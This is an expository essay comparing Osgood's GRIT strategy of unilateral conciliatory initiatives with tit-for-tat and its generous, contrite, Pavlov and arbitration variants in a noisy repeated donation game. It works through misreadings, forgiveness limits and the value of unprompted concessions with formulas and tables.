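# Unilateral conciliatory initiatives versus tit-for-tat when moves can be misread

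## The two strategies and the ways a move can be misread

Tit-for-tat and unilateral conciliatory initiatives are two strategies for getting a wary partner to cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates on the first move, then copies the partner's previous move. A player using unilateral initiatives makes small concessions the partner has not earned, and keeps making them for a while even if the partner does not reciprocate. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this strategy in his 1962 book on the nuclear arms race, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Tit-for-tat became famous some twenty years later, when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

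Players of either strategy have to read their partner's moves, and moves are easy to misread. A lost e-mail can look like a snub, and a routine military exercise like preparation for an attack. A strategy that does well when players read every move correctly may do badly when they make such mistakes.

### The donation game

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two industrial countries with trade barriers against each other. Each is better off keeping its own barriers, whatever the other does, but both would gain if all the barriers came down.

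The donation game is a particularly simple prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players decide, at the same time, whether to pay a cost c that brings the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. Paying counts as cooperation and not paying as defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's points for one round are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
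| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and score 0, although they could have scored 2 each by cooperating. Players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between 3 and −1, which averages 1 point a round, still less than the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

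Repetition encourages cooperation only if the players do not know which round will be the last. In a series of known length, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This reasoning fails when the end is uncertain, because a player who defects in one round can then lose the partner's cooperation in the next.

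Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, which can be read as the chance that there will be a next round. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating throughout earns 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, or 2/(1 − w). Defecting throughout earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is at least as good whenever w is 1/3 or more. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns (3 − w)/(1 − w²), which gives the same threshold. According to a theorem in Axelrod (2000), *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, no other plan beats tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player once w reaches that level.

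Most lasting relationships easily meet the requirement of a one-in-three chance of meeting again. The prospect of future rounds makes cooperation possible, but it also supports permanent hostility. A player who cooperates with a partner who will defect in every round loses 1 point each time and gains nothing in return, so two players who expect constant defection from each other both have reason to keep defecting.

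### Two exact rules and a looser one

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move, then copies the other side's last observed move. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* describes rules of this type by two probabilities, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and the chance after the partner has defected. For tit-for-tat, the pair is (1, 0).

Generous tit-for-tat changes only the second number. The player still opens with cooperation and always returns cooperation, but after an observed defection cooperates with a fixed probability g, so the pair is (1, g). If g is 0.1, the player answers a partner who always defects with an average of nine defections before cooperating again.

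GRIT is much less exact, since Osgood wrote it as advice to governments. In outline, a government that follows it should do the following:

1. Announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the opponent to do something in return. The invitation should leave the form of the return open, because a precise demand carries an implied threat.
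2. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything.
3. Keep the step small enough to survive being exploited, and vary the field and the place so that no single position grows weak.
4. Continue for a considerable time even without a return.
5. Answer exploitation in measure.
6. Take somewhat larger steps if the opponent returns them, and otherwise keep them at about the same level of risk.

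*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a newspaper report of a talk Osgood gave before the book came out, gives two examples of such a step. One was to turn the American early warning system into a two-way mechanism, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. The other was to withdraw from some foreign bases. Neither step would have waited for a Soviet concession, and a step is an initiative because the other side's last move did not call for it. The journal article *Unilateral Initiatives* says that such a step "only urges a 'do likewise' attitude" and does not require the other side to reciprocate.

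The six instructions combine an earlier and a later version of the proposal. Four of them (the announcement, the invitation, the graduated risk and the persistence) are in the ground rules that the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted from the 1962 book. The other two, keeping to the schedule and preserving the means for a measured response, appear explicitly in the ten rules of Osgood (1983), *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*. Sarah Bidgood (2020), a researcher on nuclear nonproliferation, notes that a list of ten criteria in a 1980 article puts much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

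Even in the later version, the fifth instruction is vague. Osgood wrote that initiatives must not cripple a country's ability to meet conventional aggression with an "appropriately graded conventional response", but the rule does not specify when a country should use that ability. Osgood also warned against mixing threats with promises. He argued that each destroys the credibility of the other, so a GRIT player who hits back may undo some of the good the concessions have done.

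There is a little evidence that proportionate retaliation need not spoil a later turn to conciliation. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had sixty women play a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The women could impose a ten-point penalty, and the opponent could retaliate with zero, five, ten or twenty points before switching to a series of honest promises to cooperate. Women who had faced equal retaliation of ten points cooperated more in the first block of promises than those who had faced five or twenty. However, the study tested promises in a laboratory game, which fall well short of a full GRIT programme.

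Bidgood cites an objection by the scholar Wheeler that applies to the sixth instruction: nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who proved trustworthy when little was at stake will stay so as the stakes rise, and the temptation to cheat grows with every round of larger steps. In the donation game, a player who takes a step ten times as large loses 10 points if the partner defects. A patient opponent could return the small steps and then defect on a large one.

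### Three kinds of kindness

Tit-for-tat, like GRIT, opens with cooperation, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to contrast them as the strategy that waits and the strategy that moves first, as people sometimes do. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) describe tit-for-tat as beginning with a cooperative choice and, a little later, write that it "does not initiate cooperation". Both remarks are true because the first is about the start of a relationship and the second is about a relationship that has gone bad, when a tit-for-tat player won't be the first to return to cooperation.

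Suppose two tit-for-tat players have both just defected. Each copies the other, so both keep defecting and score 0 in every round until the game ends. This is a lock-in, a run of mutual defection that neither player will end under tit-for-tat. If one of them switches to GRIT and cooperates, that player loses 1 point in the first round while the partner gains 3. In the second round the partner copies the concession, and if the GRIT player is still cooperating, both earn 2 points per round from then on.

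Conciliation depends heavily on persistence, and Osgood compared it to steady pounding on a nail. If a player concedes once and then goes straight back to tit-for-tat, in the second round the player copies the partner's old defection while the partner copies the concession. The two then take turns defecting, for an average of 1 point a round. Two cooperative moves in a row restore full cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, but a partner who is slower to respond requires more.

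It helps to distinguish three moves that can all seem nice. A player can cooperate at the start, before there is anything to react to. A player can forgive a defection by cooperating when tit-for-tat would punish it. And a player can concede during lock-in, when both sides have been defecting for some time.

| | Cooperates first | Forgives a defection | Concedes during a run of mutual defection |
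|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | No | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Yes | With probability g | Only by chance, with probability g each round |
| GRIT | Not specified, since Osgood wrote for rivals who were already hostile | Continues its announced steps, but may answer aggression in measure | Yes, by announced and repeated steps |

Forgiving and conceding overlap in the middle row. When two generous tit-for-tat players with g = 0.1 have fallen into mutual defection, the chance that at least one of them cooperates in the next round is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, so they wait about five rounds on average for a first friendly move. Strictly speaking, they are never locked in. But their friendly moves are random and unexplained, so a partner has little basis for distinguishing them from slips. A GRIT player concedes deliberately, announces the concession beforehand and repeats it.

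A player can combine the two strategies. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states, and found that the laboratory and inter-state studies supported using reciprocity as the general policy and unilateral initiatives to break out of lock-ins. On this view, choosing between GRIT and tit-for-tat is partly a matter of deciding when to use each.

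### How a move goes wrong

Researchers call mistakes in such games noise. An implementation error occurs when a player's move differs from the one they intended. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of someone who cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down, while the sender gets angry at the silence. A perception error occurs when a player makes the intended move but the other side misreads it. For example, someone sends a short, friendly reply, and the recipient thinks it is cold because it is short.

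Both of those mistakes are negative noise, which makes cooperation look like defection. Positive noise makes defection look like cooperation. In Van Lange and colleagues' example of a positive implementation error, Peter goes to a café after work to drink with friends, finds none of them there and comes home early, which his delighted wife takes as a kindness. A positive perception error would be a listener taking a sarcastic compliment as sincere.

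The distinction between implementation and perception errors matters because it affects who can know about the mistake. Someone whose network is down can usually see that it is down, and can apologise or at least accept an angry answer without returning it (the idea behind a variant called contrite tit-for-tat). But they may not know, since a message can vanish after it leaves the sender's machine. With a perception error, the player who made the move doesn't know it was misread until the other side retaliates, and the retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack. The side that misread the move is just as sure of its own innocence, so neither side apologises.

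Negative noise probably does more harm than positive noise. Van Lange and colleagues argue that people look hardest for an explanation when an outcome hurts them, that bad outcomes stand out because people mostly expect good ones, and that observers tend to blame a person's character when circumstances were at fault. They cite the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and the Cold War then escalated briefly but sharply.

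Positive noise can be useful in a lock-in, since a tit-for-tat player who mistakes a defection for cooperation will cooperate in the next round. But it also hides exploitation from the victim.

Several of Osgood's rules make most sense as precautions against misperception. A concession made in the middle of a feud is especially easy to mistake for a trick or a sign of weakness, so Osgood wanted each step to be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. He also wanted each step announced first, because the announcement shapes how the opponent will interpret the step. In the bare game, a tit-for-tat player can communicate only through its moves. A simulation without announcements therefore tests only one part of GRIT, the willingness to concede repeatedly, and leaves out the part meant to prevent misreading.

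The evidence needs to show which rule starts cooperation after a run of hostility, which sustains it when errors occur, and which leaves its player open to exploitation. Exploitation is the hardest of these to judge, because a player can earn less than the partner and still gain by being generous. *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example in which a generous player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the partner cooperates and 0.3 after the partner defects, while a more suspicious partner uses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. In the long run, the generous player cooperates in 9 rounds out of 16 and the suspicious one in 7. With the payoffs of the donation game, the generous player earns 0.75 points a round and the suspicious one 1.25. The generous player would still do worse by adopting the suspicious rule, because both would then cooperate in only a quarter of the rounds and earn 0.5 points each.

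## What errors do to tit-for-tat, and how much forgiveness repairs it

### One misread move

Suppose that players A and B both use tit-for-tat and have cooperated from the start. In round 2, A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, and after that neither makes a mistake. With C for cooperation and D for defection, the game goes like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
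| Player A | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Player B | C | C | C | D | C | D |

A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as a defection, so A defects in round 3. B retaliates in round 4, when A is already cooperating again because B cooperated in round 3. A then retaliates in round 5. The two keep taking turns defecting and average 1 point a round instead of 2. Both players read every move after round 2 correctly and follow tit-for-tat exactly, so the retaliation never stops by itself.

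Only another error can end the alternation. If A has defected and B has cooperated, but B mistakes A's defection for cooperation, both cooperate in the next round. If A instead mistakes B's cooperation for a defection, both defect in the next round and enter a lock-in. The lock-in lasts until one of them mistakes a defection for cooperation, which returns the pair to alternation. When errors are rare and equally likely in both directions, the pair spends a quarter of a long game in full cooperation, half alternating and a quarter in lock-in (own calculation). The average payoff is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0, or 1 point a round.

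When two tit-for-tat players move in turn, as letter writers do, a single mistake locks them into mutual defection. If A defects by accident, B copies the defection, A copies B's, and both keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake (*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2013).

When two tit-for-tat players sometimes misread each other, each ends up cooperating in only half of the rounds in the long run, however rare the errors are. Let e be the chance that a player misreads a move, the same for both kinds of move, and let x be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A tit-for-tat player cooperates after reading a cooperative move correctly or a defection wrongly, so in the long run x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x). For any e above zero, the only solution is x = ½. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found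 that tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". The same thing happens when players sometimes make a move they didn't intend. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a student paper from Delft, analyzes the four possible outcomes of a round and finds that cooperation falls from 100 percent to 50.

The error rate determines how long the decline takes. A pair that starts by cooperating has a cooperation rate of ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^(t − 1) in round t. This rate falls to 75 percent, halfway to its limit of 50 percent, after about 7 rounds if e is 0.05, 34 if e is 0.01, and 350 if e is 0.001 (own calculations). Two players who misread one move in a thousand and meet fifty times still cooperate about 95 percent of the time in their last round. The "arbitrarily low" result therefore applies to very long relationships, and plain tit-for-tat may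 be good enough for a short one with clear signals.

Errors need not be symmetric either. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let negative errors (cooperation that looks like defection) and positive errors (the reverse) have different rates. They showed that the payoff of a noisy tit-for-tat pair depends only on the ratio of the two. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoff is 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the number of negative errors for every positive one, so rivals who tend to read each other's moves in the worst light do worse. If negative errors are three times as likely as positive ones, each player earns 0.5 points a round. If all errors are negative, the pair never leaves mutual defection once it starts, and the long-run payoff is 0.

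### How fast forgiveness works

Generous tit-for-tat players forgive a defection with probability g, so each retaliation may be the last. If nobody makes another mistake, one misread move leads to an average of (1 − g)/g retaliatory defections (own calculation), which is nine when g is 0.1 and two when g is ⅓. When g is 0, the retaliation never ends.

In practice, further mistakes occur, so any calculation of the cooperation rate has to include them. Suppose again that each player misreads any given move with probability e.

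After the partner cooperates, a generous player defects only by misreading the move and then failing to forgive it. The chance of cooperating is therefore

p = 1 − e(1 − g).

After the partner defects, the player cooperates either by misreading the move or by reading it correctly and forgiving it:

q = e + (1 − e)g.

The difference between the two is

r = p − q = (1 − 2e)(1 − g).

A player's responsiveness is how much more likely the player is to cooperate if the partner cooperates than if the partner defects. Errors and forgiveness both lower it. Responsiveness is 1 for a player who never forgives (g = 0) and makes no errors, and 0 for one who always forgives.

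If both players use the same rule, their long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = px + q(1 − x), so x = q/(1 − r). Written out, it is

x = [e + (1 − e)g] / [1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − g)].

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, give a general formula for any two players who react only to each other's last move. It reduces to q/(1 − r) when the players are alike. Putting perception errors into p and q is own working, as are the figures in this table:

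| Error rate e | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 61% | 78% |

With b = 3 and c = 1, each player's payoff is twice the cooperation rate. At an error rate of 5 percent, forgiving one defection in ten (g = 0.1) raises the payoff from 1 point to about 1.53, and forgiving one in three raises it to about 1.83. When errors are rare, then, a little forgiveness brings most of the gain. When players misread a fifth of all moves, g = 0.1 raises the payoff only a little, because new quarrels start before the old ones have ended.

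Forgiveness helps even more when all the errors are negative. If 5 percent of cooperative moves are misread as defections and defections are never misread, a tit-for-tat pair ends in permanent defection. With the same errors, a pair with g = 0.1 cooperates about 69 percent of the time and a pair with g = ⅓ about 91 percent (own calculations).

### The limit on forgiveness

By the formula alone, g = 1 would be best, because misreadings do no harm when players forgive everything, but it would also let a partner defect in every round without retaliation. Molander's second result was that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing its user to exploitation, and his limit on that generosity is still the standard one.

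It depends on four payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperating partner, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. In the form that Núñez Rodríguez and Neves quote, rearranged slightly, the limit on g is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Each expression rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R in the first round. In the next round, the partner is punished with probability 1 − g and loses R − S if punished. The defection brings no net gain as long as (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, and solving for g gives the first expression. A partner who always defects earns T when forgiven and P otherwise, for an average of P + g(T − P). This is no more than R as long as g is no greater than the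 second expression.

The two limits can differ. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a player can forgive up to half of all defections and still be safe from constant defectors. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* also gives this figure. But a player who forgives more than a third can be exploited by occasional defections, so the overall limit is ⅓.

In the donation game both expressions equal 1 − c/b, which is ⅔ in the running example. They are equal because the game is additive, meaning that a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and another that depends on the partner's. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, show that in any additive game, the partner of a player who reacts only to the partner's last move can do at least as well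 by always making the same move as by following any other plan. Comparing always cooperating with always defecting is therefore enough to determine whether the partner can gain by exploiting such a player.

That makes it easy to add errors (own working). Against a generous player with error-adjusted probabilities p and q, a partner who always cooperates earns bp − c a round, and one who always defects earns bq. Cooperation is at least as profitable if b(p − q) ≥ c, or in other words if the responsiveness r is at least c/b. Since r = (1 − 2e)(1 − g), the limit becomes

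g ≤ 1 − (c/b)/(1 − 2e).

In the running example, the highest forgiveness rate that still deters defection is ⅔ without errors. It falls to about 0.63 when players misread 5 percent of moves, 0.58 at 10 percent and 0.44 at 20 percent, and reaches zero when they misread a third. Above that error rate, even a player who never forgives is too unpredictable to deter defection, because the partner gains more by saving the cost of cooperating than by influencing the next reply.

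When players misread each other more often, they need more forgiveness to repair cooperation, but the amount they can offer while still deterring defection falls. At e = 0.05, a pair at that limit cooperates about 97 percent of the time, but at e = 0.2 it can cooperate at most 83 percent of the time within the limit.

Against a player with g = ⅓ and e = 0.05, a partner who always cooperates earns 1.90 points a round, one who uses the same generous rule earns 1.83, and one who always defects earns 1.10. If the player raises g to 0.7, which is over the limit, the partner earns more by always defecting (2.15) than by always cooperating (1.96).

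In the first set of figures, the partner does slightly better by always cooperating than by using generous tit-for-tat, because a generous player still sometimes retaliates against moves that were never defections. If people copy whatever earns most, a community of generous players can drift towards unconditional cooperation, which leaves it open to defectors. Boyd and Mathew (2021) call this route indirect invasion. Lesigang and colleagues' conditions imply that, once there are errors, generous tit-for-tat is an exact equilibrium only when g is right at the limit, where the partner earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Below the limit, a partner cannot gain by exploiting a generous player, but the rule may not last in a population.

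"Safe" here also means only that the limit leaves a partner who cares about long-run points no reason to defect. A partner who defects anyway, out of malice or short-sightedness, still benefits from the forgiveness. In the running example, a player with g = ⅓ cooperates with a constant defector in 37 percent of rounds and loses 0.37 points a round, while a tit-for-tat player with the same error rate loses only 0.05.

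The limit is a little lower still if the relationship may end, because the partner's reward for cooperating comes a round later. If the chance of another round is w, r must be at least c/(wb). Boyd and Mathew used w = 0.95 with the same b and c as the running example, and found that the highest safe g falls from about 0.6 when errors are rare to less than 0.4 when they are common. The limit falls more slowly in their model than in the formula above because the only errors in it turn intended cooperation into defection.

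Boyd and Mathew write that nobody has ever measured the rate of perception errors in real relationships. They argue that it must be high, since partners often have incomplete information about each other's circumstances and judge fairness in their own favour. They report that researchers have assumed error rates of 12.5 to 15 percent in laboratory experiments. A player who doesn't know e cannot calculate the limit, and the cautious choice is a g well below it. This caution sacrifices little cooperation as long as errors are rare. At e = 0.01, a pair with g = ⅓ already cooperates 98 percent of the time.

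### Two ways of correcting errors without forgiving at random

Generous players forgive by lottery, so they let off deliberate defections as often as mistakes. Two other rules use more information.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. Both players begin in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting, unless the player is in good standing and the partner is in bad standing, and regains it by cooperating. A contrite player defects when it is in good standing and its partner is not, and otherwise cooperates. It therefore punishes only wrongdoers, and accepts punishment after doing wrong.

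Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, does not use standing. A player repeats its last move if the partner cooperated, which counts as a win, and otherwise switches. In other words, the player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

The next table shows what happens after one error in round 2 when both players use the same rule. A's move comes first in each pair. In a slip, A means to cooperate but defects, and notices the error. In a misreading, A mistakes B's cooperation for a defection.

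| Rule and error in round 2 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite, A slips | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite, A misreads B | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Pavlov, A slips | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Pavlov, A misreads B | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Suppose two Pavlov players, A and B, are cooperating when A misreads a move. A believes that cooperating has just paid badly, so A switches to defection in round 3. That defection earns A 3 points, so A repeats it in round 4. B lost a point by cooperating in round 3, so B also defects in round 4. Both then earn nothing, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. The brief mutual defection restores cooperation because it gives both players the same reason to switch at the same time.

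Slips and misreadings reduce cooperation equally between Pavlov players, because a Pavlov player never has to work out who was at fault. With either kind of error, each player cooperates with probability 1 − e after matching moves and e after different moves. The long-run cooperation rate is (1 − e)(1 − 2e + 4e²), which is 86 percent at e = 0.05 (own calculation).

However, a constant defector can exploit Pavlov. Against one, a Pavlov player gets 0 points, switches to cooperation, loses a point and switches back, so it cooperates in every other round and the defector averages b/2. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that constant defection therefore pays better than Pavlov among Pavlov players once the cost of cooperating exceeds half the benefit. In the running example the cost is a third of the benefit, so a defector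 averages 1.5 points per round, less than the 2 a Pavlov player would earn. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pavlov also no longer corrects errors when the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, propose a more careful version, Prudent Pavlov, in which a player resumes cooperating only after two rounds of mutual defection. Cooperation recovers from both slips and misreadings, and a constant defector can exploit the player only every third round. Applied to the donation game, their stability condition allows a cost of up to two-thirds of the benefit in a long relationship, compared with half for Pavlov.

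### Why contrition fails when nobody knows who erred

Contrite tit-for-tat deals with slips efficiently. In the first row of the table, A slips in round 2 and loses good standing. In round 3, B punishes A, and A cooperates because it knows the punishment is fair. Over those two rounds, each player earns 3 points once and loses 1 point once, so the score is even, and both cooperate in round 4. The recovery requires no forgiveness, and a partner who defects on purpose gains no more than against ordinary tit-for-tat.

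The misreading in the second row produces the same endless alternation as tit-for-tat. A thinks that B has defected without cause, defects in round 3 and considers the matter closed. B knows of no offence that would justify A's defection, so B punishes A in round 4. A sees that as a second offence by B. Boerlijst and colleagues set the two players' views of the game side by side, and each player sees all of their own defections as justified.

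If perception errors are the only errors, contrite tit-for-tat and ordinary tit-for-tat are identical (own working). A contrite player departs from tit-for-tat only when they believe they are in bad standing. A player who carries out every move as intended never believes this, because they defect only after seeing what looks like an unjustified defection. The long-run cooperation rate is therefore again 50 percent.

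The contrast is clearest when both kinds of error occur at a rate of 5 percent. I calculated all the figures myself. The rate for contrite players who slip is 1/(1 + 2e), assuming both players see every slip.

| Rule, used by both players | Slips that both players see | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = ⅓ | 88% | 92% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 91% | 50% |
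| Pavlov | 86% | 86% |

If 5 percent of moves go wrong, even players who always try to cooperate succeed only 95 percent of the time, so contrite players come close to the best possible result in the first column. In the second column, they do as badly as they would without contrition. Generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov are less sensitive to the source of the error because neither requires the players to agree on who defected first.

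Whether a player knows about an error matters more than its technical type. Boyd and Mathew model a player who defects by accident but believes that they cooperated, while the partner sees the actual move. This is an implementation error in the terms used so far, but contrition fails here too, because the player doesn't know about the error.

Disputes between groups can have the same structure. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on cooperation between parties with conflicting historical narratives, argues that such conflicts rule out apologies because each side thinks the other owes it one. It adds that most formal theories of cooperation assume the players agree on what has happened. Contrite tit-for-tat depends on that agreement, so *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) treats standing as public information that the players need in addition to their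 own record of the moves.

Boyd and Mathew propose a remedy that creates that public information. In their arbitration tit-for-tat, a player who sees an unjustified defection asks a third party to rule on it. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the accused player falls into bad standing; otherwise, the player who complained does. The player who loses the ruling cooperates through one round of punishment, after which both are in good standing again.

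The ruling restores cooperation even when it is wrong, because both players act on it whatever they privately believe. Accuracy still matters for deterrence, since random rulings would punish honest players as often as cheats. With b = 3 and c = 1, the arbitrator has to be correct about 75 percent of the time when errors are rare. Below that, players do better to let an apparent defection pass than to risk losing the case. When errors are common, the required accuracy is about 80 percent, because less reliable rulings would make deliberate defection worthwhile.

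## When an unprompted concession pays

Forgiveness, contrition and arbitration repair a relationship in which both players usually cooperate. To end a lock-in, one player has to cooperate first and lose a point. Whether later gains make up for that loss depends on how the partner responds.

### Two concessions in a row

With a tit-for-tat partner, one concession only leads the players to take turns defecting, while two in a row restore full cooperation. The table shows both cases for A and B, two tit-for-tat players in a lock-in who never misread each other. Each cell gives A's move, then B's, then A's points.

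| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concedes once | C, D: −1 | D, C: 3 | C, D: −1 | D, C: 3 |
| A concedes twice | C, D: −1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

A has to make the second concession before seeing B's response to the first. B responds in round 2, at the same time as A makes its next choice, so if A waits for the response, A defects in the round when B cooperates. Osgood's advice to keep conceding without reciprocation therefore makes sense even with a partner who responds as fast as the game allows.

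Let w again be the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round, and let it be 0.9. Conceding once earns A −1 + 3w − w² + 3w³ − …, or about 8.9 points over the whole future. Conceding twice earns −1 + 2w/(1 − w), or 17 points. Staying in the lock-in earns 0.

If B is a constant defector, A loses 1 + w, or 1.9 points, by conceding twice, and can then stop. Let s be the chance that B is a reciprocator. Conceding twice raises A's expected score if 17s is more than 1.9(1 − s), which requires s to be above about 10 percent (own working). The general threshold for s is c(1 − w²)/[w(b − wc)]. It falls to 5 percent at w = 0.95 and rises to 60 percent at w = 0.5, so A needs a much higher chance of facing a reciprocator when the interaction may end soon.

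These odds are low because B responds to a single concession. After a long feud, B may want to see more. If B cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row, A has to concede four times before seeing any response, and the chance that B will ever respond has to be at least 22 percent. If B wants five cooperative moves, the figure is 38 percent. If B wants eleven, conceding loses points even when A is certain of the response, so Osgood's "considerable time" can be too long (own calculations at w = 0.9).

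A may also hope that B will concede first. That would give A 21 points instead of 17, but each round of waiting shrinks the gains from cooperation by a tenth. Waiting one round is worthwhile only if B is more than 63 percent likely to concede in that round (own calculation). If each player believes the other is about to concede, both can wait for a long time.

### What misreadings do to the value of a concession

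The value of A's concession depends on B's responsiveness, which is r = 1 − 2e if both players use tit-for-tat and misread each move with probability e.

Suppose A cooperates in one round where tit-for-tat calls for defection, and follows tit-for-tat afterwards. A pays c at once. In the next round, B's chance of cooperating is higher by r, which is worth wrb to A. In the round after that, A is copying B, so A's own chance of cooperating is higher by r², at a cost of w²r²c. The effect keeps passing between the two players and shrinks by a factor of r each time. Its total value to A (own working) is

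−c + wrb − w²r²c + w³r³b − … = (wrb − c)/(1 − w²r²).

The next table gives this value for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.95. The last column shows the lowest probability that B plays tit-for-tat, rather than always defecting, at which A gains on average from conceding once.

| Error rate e | Responsiveness r | Value of one concession | Lowest chance that B reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.0 | 5% |
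| 0.01 | 0.98 | 13.5 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 49% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 86% |

An error rate of 5 percent removes more than two-thirds of the concession's value, and at about 32 percent the value reaches zero. The conceding side still gives up only one point, but the effect of the concession wears off faster as errors become more common. Half of the effect is gone in about seven rounds at an error rate of 5 percent, and in less than two at 20 percent.

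If B uses tit-for-tat, the formula gives A the same gain from conceding in the middle of an alternation as in a lock-in, because the donation game is additive. B gains more from the concession than A does, 8.0 points against 5.8 at an error rate of 5 percent. This does not matter to a player who counts only their own points, but a government that measures itself against its rival may refuse a step that would benefit both.

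A concession has a positive value if wrb is greater than c. This is the same condition that limits generosity, viewed from the partner's side. Player A gains from cooperating only if player B is responsive enough, which requires B to be ready to retaliate, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

An unprompted concession is therefore worth most with a partner who retaliates strictly and reads moves accurately, and least with a very forgiving one. Suppose both players use generous tit-for-tat with g = ⅓ and misread 5 percent of moves. Responsiveness is then 0.9 × ⅔, or 0.6, and one concession is worth 1.05 points, the same as between strict players who misread 20 percent of moves. If B forgives right up to the safe limit, a concession is worth nothing, but A loses little because such a forgiving partner will soon cooperate anyway.

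### Errors in one direction

If players misread cooperation at rate n (negative errors) and defection at rate m (positive errors), a partner's responsiveness is 1 − n − m, so both kinds of error weaken it equally. The formula for the value of a concession stays the same. The two kinds of error differ in how the relationship develops if nobody concedes.

If two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, misread 5 percent of cooperative moves and never misread a defection, their cooperation rate falls to one half after about 14 rounds, and they eventually defect permanently. If instead they misread 5 percent of defections and never misread cooperation, mutual defection ends by itself. After about ten rounds on average, one player mistakes a defection for cooperation, and the two begin taking turns cooperating and defecting. About twenty rounds later, a second mistake of the same kind brings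 full cooperation, which lasts because neither player ever misreads it.

The table compares waiting with conceding twice for a player in a lock-in, at w = 0.95 (own calculations).

| | Negative errors only | Positive errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run result without initiatives | Permanent defection | Permanent cooperation |
| A's future points from waiting | 0 | 19.5 |
| A's future points from conceding twice | 18.0 | 37.0 |

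Under positive noise, cooperation will come without an initiative, but an initiative is still worth 17.5 points here, nearly as much as under negative noise, because A is impatient. By waiting thirty rounds, A loses about half of the possible points at w = 0.95 but only about a sixth at w = 0.99.

Under negative noise, A has to keep taking initiatives because each restored period of cooperation decays as the first did. Suppose A concedes twice whenever both players have just defected, recognises every lock-in correctly, and otherwise follows tit-for-tat. With 5 percent negative errors, A then starts a new initiative about once every 31 rounds. In the long run, A earns 1.21 points a round instead of 0, and B earns 1.35 (own calculations).

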